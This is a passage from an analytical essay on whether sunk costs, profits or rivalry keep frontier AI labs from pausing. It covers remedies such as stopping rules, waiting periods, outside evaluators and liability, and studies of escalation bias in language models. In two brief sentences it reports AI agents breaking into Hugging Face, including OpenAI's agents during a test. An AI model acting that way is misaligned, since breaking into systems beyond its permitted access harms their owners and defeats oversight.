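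Anthropic makes a different argument, that pausing alone would not reduce the risk. If so, even a lab that cared about everybody would keep going. Pachocki gives a related reason, which he considers the strongest for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He argues that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. The same reasoning applies to countries, and Fortune (2026) reports a long-standing worry that a pause would give China an advantage.

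This argument depends on what rivals would do if one lab stopped, and critics think the labs treat that as more fixed than it is. Amodei hopes that a leading lab with good safety practices will push others to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also pushes others to build superintelligence faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a lone pause by the leader would slow the field somewhat and do more good than the argument allows. Mowshowitz adds that a lab can set an example from second place, which Amodei also partly accepts.

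In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the labs decide. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race while it prepared to sell shares and told investors of a potential $30tn market. A company in that position has an obvious interest in believing that its falling behind would be dangerous.

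Rivalry is also a weak argument against short pauses. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without waiting for its rivals, although its chief executive calls that delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down.

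Someone who sincerely believes that stopping alone is useless should want a joint stop with rivals. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so verifiably, according to Lawfare, a legal news site. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was then worth almost $1tn and preparing to go public. The offer is some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic doesn't have to give anything up until somebody can check that rivals have stopped. Uncertainty about antitrust law also discourages the labs from making such a deal among themselves.

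By November Amodei was describing a pause as undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company's own judgement of the risk, which a bias would distort.

### Profits, other people's losses and honest disagreement

A lab also has future revenue to protect. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate by PitchBook, a financial data company, that Anthropic's revenue must reach $345–450bn in 2030 to justify its mid-2026 valuation. That is five to seven times its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. A long pause would put this growth at risk, however much the company has already spent. Quartz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

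Labs sometimes give up money. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, lost a $200m contract, and told a court that the dispute had put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Yet its value rose from $380bn to $965bn between February and late May. According to the essay, customers and investors reward a refusal they can see, but have no way to reward a lab for deciding not to train a model. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of whether it would give up a training run.

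The incentive to continue is strongest when the harm would fall mostly on other people. Take a lab that gains $50bn by continuing, with a 1% chance of causing $10tn of damage. The expected harm is $100bn, so on these figures it should stop. But a company worth $1tn can't lose more than $1tn, so its own expected loss is only $10bn and it comes out $40bn ahead. The result depends on the chance of disaster:

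| Chance of disaster | Expected result for the lab | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | +$47bn | +$20bn |
| 1% | +$40bn | −$50bn |
| 6% | −$10bn | −$550bn |

At risks between 0.5% and 5%, the lab gains by continuing while people as a whole lose, so its leaders could estimate every figure correctly and still choose to continue. The last column leaves out what customers gain beyond what they pay. If that gain were more than $50bn, continuing at a 1% risk would be worthwhile for people as a whole.

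Courts can make a company pay for some of the damage it causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6–12 months, a group of AI agents similar to but more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1tn could pay for $300bn of damage, but not $10tn. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient, because "the incentives do not line up".

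Some people would continue AI development because they think the warnings are wrong. The Internet Governance Project (2026) pointed out that three years after a 2023 open letter called for a pause, humanity had survived and US unemployment was only 4.3%. Someone could find this convincing without owning shares in a lab or having a past decision to defend. But it is weak evidence about much more capable models. Amodei also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, but only because models then could not act coherently in the world.

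### Would a newcomer make the same choice?

People who have never put money or effort into a lab have no past spending to justify. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 are the nearest public example. They bought into a company that plans to keep building more capable models, which suggests that expected profits are enough to make people want that work to continue. But people who thought the risks too high could choose not to buy, so the buyers are not typical newcomers. They would also bear very little of the harm.

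A better test would use a newcomer who has the lab's evidence but no financial interest in the decision. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. If these evaluators recommended stopping and the company went on, the cause could be bias or self-interest, which the evaluators don't share. If they agreed with the company, bias wouldn't be needed to explain its choice, but it could still be present, because a biased executive and a careful outsider can reach the same answer.

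### Did labs loosen their limits as they came close to binding?

Anthropic's original policy tied safeguards to levels of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with less precise ones, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause. It wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

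*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic was worth more at each policy change, from about $4bn when it made the promise to $380bn when it withdrew it. But Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have come at a higher value than the last. A company's value also reflects the profits people expect from it, not what it has already spent.

Another explanation for the timing is that a company is most likely to discover that a limit is badly designed when it tries to apply it. Anthropic reported that some of the safeguards it would have needed at the higher levels might be impossible without government help. The research organisation RAND wrote that one of its own standards for protecting a model's weights was "currently not possible" to meet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the decision to give up hard commitments, but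 thinks breaking them openly is more honest than changing them quietly just before a release.

The commitments Anthropic kept are better evidence about bias than the timing of the change. In May 2025, when its models came close to an earlier threshold, it applied the safeguards that the policy required, at what it called a reasonable cost. It dropped the commitments that would have been very expensive or impossible to keep. This suggests that future costs drove the decision, whereas sunk-cost bias would depend on past spending. The change also didn't prevent the six-week delay in the autumn. Bias is still possible, since leaders reluctant to waste past spending might be quicker to decide that a limit is unrealistic.

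### Do the people who approved the spending read the evidence differently?

Past spending could distort a decision by making the people responsible underestimate the risk. These four people have seen frontier labs' work from the inside. Their views come from Axios and the essays by Amodei and Pachocki.

| Person | Role | View of the risk | What they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 | Labs are racing to build systems that may be impossible to control | Leaving, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly |
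| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Staying, since Anthropic is trying its best |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No lab can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer | Continuing, with slowdowns as needed |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | The right choices can make the risks very small | Slowing down but not pausing |

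The most optimistic of the four is the chief executive responsible for Anthropic's spending, as the bias explanation predicts. Meta is similarly split. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief scientist signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talking too much about "doom".

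Optimists are more likely to start AI companies and approve huge contracts, and the people most worried by the risks are more likely to leave. As with Staw's students, the difference in opinion could have existed before the spending.

The table also shows less disagreement about the danger than about what to do. Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the risk, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Much of their disagreement seems to be about whether a worried researcher does more good inside a lab, a question close to the rivalry argument.

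Following one person over time is more informative. Amodei's company took on hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments in 2026, and over the same period he became convinced that development had to slow down. If past spending were the main influence on his judgement, he should have become less worried. But nobody can observe whether he would have become even more worried without the commitments.

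### Does willingness to continue rise with past spending?

The most direct test for bias would compare decisions made after different amounts of past spending, but it works only if the prospects are equal. Labs' spending and their pauses both increased in 2026, which would be evidence against the bias if the warnings had not also become more serious, giving the labs better reasons to stop. Comparing companies has the same problem. Alphabet has spent far more on equipment than Anthropic, but its advertising business gives it different prospects.

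To identify bias, a researcher would need an event that changed past costs without changing future value, as stock-market movements did in Guenzel's study of takeovers. A change in energy prices might work. Anthropic bears the fuel cost at some of its data centres without a cap, so a brief jump in gas prices would raise what it had spent without changing the value of its next model. The researcher could then check whether labs that had paid more were slower to stop after similar warnings. However, Guenzel needed hundreds of takeovers to detect an effect, and only a few labs have paused development, each only a few times, so even with an ideal price change, researchers would probably be unable to detect an effect for many years.

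### Why the diagnosis matters

In the earlier example, a lab gains $50bn by continuing, with a 1% chance of causing $10tn of damage. Suppose its chief executive dislikes wasting past investment so much that continuing seems worth $60bn. An independent adviser might persuade the chief executive to use the correct figure, but the lab would still continue because its own expected loss is only $10bn. If a government instead charged the lab in advance for the full expected harm of $100bn, the lab would stop even if its chief executive were still biased.

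If a lab continues out of self-interest and critics blame bias, its executives can truthfully reply that they ignored past spending, without addressing the harm to other people. When a lab continues because of its rivals, neither better advice nor a fee on that lab alone will make the world safer if a more careless lab takes its place. If executives honestly doubt the warnings, they need better evidence about the risks.

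Correcting a bias changes the decision when the incentives are already right and the choice is close. If the expected harm is $55bn and the lab has to pay all of it, a chief executive who correctly values continuing at $50bn will stop, but one whose bias raises that estimate to $60bn will continue.

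## What makes it easier to stop?

A remedy has to fit the cause of the escalation. Teaching executives to ignore sunk costs will not stop a lab that keeps going because of profits or rivals. Psychologists and management researchers have mostly tested remedies for self-justification, while most proposals for AI deal with incentives and competition.

### Remedies in the laboratory

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared six techniques. Participants made an investment, learned that it was doing badly and decided how much more to spend. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise the results:

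| Technique | What participants were told | Spending after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum goals | Set targets, and change course if the project misses them | Fell |
| Threat reduction | Worry less about having to justify the first decision | Fell |
| Accountability for the process | Assessors will judge how you reach your decision | Fell |
| Accountability for the outcome | Assessors will judge how well your first investment did | Rose |
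| Thorough decision-making | List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | Did not fall |
| Self-diagnosis | Your decisions show how able you are | Did not fall |

This looks like self-justification, since people spent less when failure was less threatening and more when they expected to answer for the result, but the accountability results failed to replicate in a 2021 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*. They found no effect when they copied the original procedure as closely as they could, or when they used stronger instructions and more people. They did not retest minimum goals, the technique closest to fixing a stopping condition in advance.

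A 1997 study by Boulding and colleagues supports setting stopping conditions in advance. Better information did not make managers more willing to drop failing new products, because they distorted it to justify continuing. The most effective procedures were giving the later decision to someone else and committing managers to a predetermined stopping rule. Some managers in the study wrote their own rule, but Pala and colleagues, who also describe the study, don't list that among the most effective procedures. This matters for AI because labs mostly write their own rules.

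Information may help more if it explains why a project is failing. Pala and colleagues had students back a discount strategy for a supermarket chain and then told them it was going badly. Students who got no help put in another €624,000 on average, out of a possible €1m. Those given a list of the factors affecting the business put in €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors influence one another put in €433,000. Only the diagram made a statistically significant difference, and the results covered only 116 students.

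### Giving the decision to someone else

Staw and Ross advised organisations to replace the managers of a troubled project halfway through, or to have different people make the first and later decisions. Dunegan and colleagues tested this advice in their study of an engineering firm. They told half the participants to imagine that they had approved the first $100,000 and the other half that a predecessor had. These are the numbers who chose to spend the remaining $40,000, although stopping was the better bet:

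| Feedback on the first decision | Participant was responsible | Predecessor was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 50% of the responsible participants and 45% of the others continued, so changing the decision-maker made little difference on average. The change helped only when the feedback had praised the first decision.

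Answers to a second question make a better case for newcomers. The researchers asked for the lowest chance of success at which each participant would continue. Stopping meant a certain loss of $60,000 and failure meant a loss of $100,000, so continuing was worthwhile above a 40% chance. People who had inherited the project set their minimum at about that threshold on average, whichever feedback they read. Participants responsible for the project set an average minimum of 29% after praise and 49% after blame. Individual answers varied a lot, though, and many newcomers chose to continue at a 20% chance.

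Dunegan and colleagues concluded that firms could keep the original managers and describe setbacks more harshly. That seems risky in a real firm, where managers usually report setbacks themselves and have a reason to hide them if they expect blame.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that watched a loan more closely, or gave it to other staff, once the borrower's risk rating became bad enough. The loan officers, who had a say in the ratings, avoided these safeguards by being slow to move borrowers into riskier categories. So a safeguard that starts at a threshold can make people less willing to admit that they have reached it.

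A lab that decides whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold is in the same position as the loan officers. OpenAI's rule for Astra made this kind of avoidance harder, because an unclear result was enough to trigger the rule. Outside judges would also help, but *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, a psychology article, warns that external oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have adverse effects.

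### Denver's baggage system

*Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, counts redirecting a project, as well as cancelling it, as de-escalation. Denver redirected the baggage system project at its new airport.

Denver planned to open its new airport in October 1993, with computer-controlled carts carrying bags on rails between the terminal and the aircraft. The carts did not work properly, and the city postponed the opening several times. *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides what followed into four phases.

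The first phase was recognising the problem. In the spring of 1994 the system threw and damaged bags during a test in front of reporters, and the city postponed the opening again without setting a new date. In the second phase, the city re-examined its plan by hiring Logplan, a German consulting firm that had not built the system. In the third, it looked for an alternative. In August 1994 the mayor, Wellington Webb, ordered a conventional backup system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts, at a cost of about $50m. The last phase was the exit. The airport opened in February 1995 with a much smaller automated system that handled only United Airlines' outgoing bags. United stopped using it in 2005.

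The delay was costing the city roughly $1m a day, so a $50m backup was worth buying if it would open the airport more than 50 days sooner. What the city had already spent on the automated system made no difference to that calculation.

The backup also made stopping easier politically, because Webb did not have to choose between the automated system and no airport, or declare the whole system a failure. The visible daily cost probably helped too. California had no such pressure when it commissioned a child-support computer system in 1992 under a three-year, $75.5m contract. By 1995 the system was unfinished and its estimated cost had reached $260m.

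An AI lab's equivalent of the tugs and carts is an older model that it understands better and can keep selling. OpenAI had such a model during both of its pauses in 2026. A lab would find it much harder to go back if it had moved all its customers and its own research onto the newest model.

### Waiting periods and outside judges

In November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for a law on frontier labs. Mowshowitz lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

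A compulsory wait counters the tendency of projects to continue while managers are undecided, and it prevents a biased chief executive from shortening the review. It delays research by less than its full length because work goes on with the older model. If the new model makes research 50% faster, a lab that waits 90 days does the work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days.

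Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has already adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days. On the same assumption, the company loses about five days. Parekh, citing Reuters, adds that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, which included its six-week delay to pretraining. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors do not always punish a lab for slowing down.

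The main weakness of a waiting period is that work resumes at the end unless somebody objects. It gives people time to find a problem but doesn't define which problems would be bad enough to stop the work. Anthropic's promise to stop if it lost confidence in building AI safely also leaves this undefined. In laboratory experiments, the stopping rules that worked best were set beforehand and did not depend on how managers later interpreted the evidence.

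Evaluators inside labs address a different cause of escalation, which is that bad news gets lost on its way up. In the earlier example, engineers put a project's chance of success at 50% and the chief executive heard 65%. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the engineers' figure directly. Evaluators also did not approve the spending, so they have no decision of their own to defend. However, accounting researchers have argued that consultants who belong to the same organisation as a project's managers are less willing to disagree with them. Evaluators who spend years in a lab's offices could develop the same reluctance, especially if the lab chooses and pays them.

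Evaluators also need somebody who can act on what they find. According to Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law. Two of them bear most directly on stopping:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This shifts the burden of proof, since an undecided regulator would leave the model unreleased. But approval before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
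- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once.

Liability is the only one of these measures that works on the externality directly, up to the limit of what a company can pay.

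David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. A rich lab can afford audits more easily than a start-up. The speed limit is a less convincing example, because it would apply only to a company with a much stronger model than before, and it would restrict the leading labs the most.

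### Making it cheaper to stop

None of these measures helps a lab that wants to pause but can't afford to. In the earlier example of a lab worth $400bn, a pause cost $20bn on average because it cut the lab's chance of paying its bills from 95% to 90%. If the lab's computing contracts let it suspend payments during a safety pause, and that chance fell only to 94%, the pause would cost $4bn on average.

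A supplier would charge for a clause that eased a lab's obligations during a safety pause. Because other customers could use most AI chips, the charge might be fairly small if only one lab was likely to pause, but suppliers would probably need government insurance to cover a pause by every lab. The contract would also have to say who decides whether a pause is about safety, or labs would use the clause whenever demand was weak.

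Compensation is a stronger version of the same idea. LILCO gave up its finished Shoreham plant once the state offered it a secure income. In the earlier example of a lab that gains $50bn by continuing and risks $10bn of its own value, a payment of a little over $40bn would persuade it to stop. People as a whole would be $50bn better off, not counting the payment, which only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders.

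A lab that expects to be paid for stopping has less reason to avoid dangerous projects in the first place, and might exaggerate how much it was giving up. Covering only the bills a lab can't avoid during a halt, and none of its lost profits, would reduce this problem while still removing the threat of bankruptcy.

### Rules for every competitor

When rivalry keeps projects going, stopping them requires a rule that applies to every competitor. In the earlier example of two labs, each gained $30bn by racing, so a penalty of more than $30bn for racing would make both pause. If inspectors would catch only half of those who broke the rule, the penalty would have to exceed $60bn. Checking whether rivals have stopped is therefore at least as important as the size of the penalty.

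The "Pacing the Frontier" petition calls for an international framework of this kind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the expected explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Signing together may also have made it easier for employees to say something their managers might not want to hear. But such a framework would take time to negotiate.

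In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, criticises Amodei's plan. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so international coordination is probably necessary, but Amodei rarely mentions it. On this view, a 90-day wait is far too short.

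Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a deal. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. American labs would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

If labs pause before the talks begin, disagreement prolongs the pause instead of giving them more time to develop AI. But the United States would risk giving up part of its lead before it knew China's answer. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement over a pause comes down to how hard each of them thinks it is to make AI safe. The United States might be able to slow down on its own and keep its lead if another year of careful work would be enough, but not if it would take ten.

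### Would AI advisers escalate less?

A language model has no career to protect, so it might seem a good judge of whether to stop. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials on one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Their first experiment repeated Staw's. The model gave these average amounts, out of $20m, to the division that had received the first investment:

| | Model chose the division | Predecessor chose it |
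|---|---|---|
| Good results | $14.41m | $14.19m |
| Bad results | $4.65m | $5.18m |

In the 2025 replication, people gave $8.41m to a failing division they had chosen themselves. The model cut a failing division's funding much more sharply than people did. It also gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one a predecessor had chosen, which is the opposite of what self-justification would predict.

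In the second experiment, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, which Barkett and colleagues interpret as rational advice. Oddly, though, it supported moving money away from a successful division 86% of the time and away from a failing one only 13%.

In the third experiment, two copies of the model discussed the investment before deciding. They escalated in 46% of cases when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99% when they decided as equals. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The two groups' averages imply an overall average of about 73%, while the paper gives 49%. If the reported difference is right, it would be a serious warning about committees of AI agents.

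In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50m budget. The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, and an executive whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, so the model may simply have played the part well.

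These results are also old. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and it has since released several much more capable generations. Later studies, on newer models and different tasks, do not all agree:

- Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with about 35 percentage points in people. Telling the model which experiment it was in made no difference. But the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy to find.
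- *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task in which people tend to stick with goals they would do better to drop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, and other models ranged from one extreme to the other.
- Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents that had to search documents for an answer, which is closer to real research than dividing an imaginary budget.

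Xiao and Yu gave each agent a record of ten earlier steps, which either followed a trail that led nowhere or were irrelevant searches. They then checked whether the agent went on to search along the productive path. Eight of the nine models were less likely to do so after the dead-end trail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched to the productive path about 85% of the time after the dead end, compared with 100% after the irrelevant searches. The rate fell by 5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 87% to 23.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

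Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference. So these agents can get stuck on a failing path, but apparently not to justify their earlier choices. The instruction to continue "from where you left off" might also have encouraged them to keep pursuing the earlier searches, since the irrelevant searches left them nothing to continue.

An AI adviser would probably be less defensive than the executive who approved the spending, but the project history it reads could still sway it. It would also depend on the people who brief it. If a project's managers describe its prospects too favourably, even a model that reasons perfectly will recommend continuing, as a human chief executive would. A lab that consults its own model has a further problem, because it trained the model and may be asking whether to build that model's successor.

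A board could give an AI model the same evidence twice, once with the history of spending and once without it, a test that nobody can run on a human executive. If the recommendation changed, and the history contained nothing relevant to the future, past spending would be the reason. If the model recommended stopping both times and the executives still wanted to continue, the board would at least know to ask them why.
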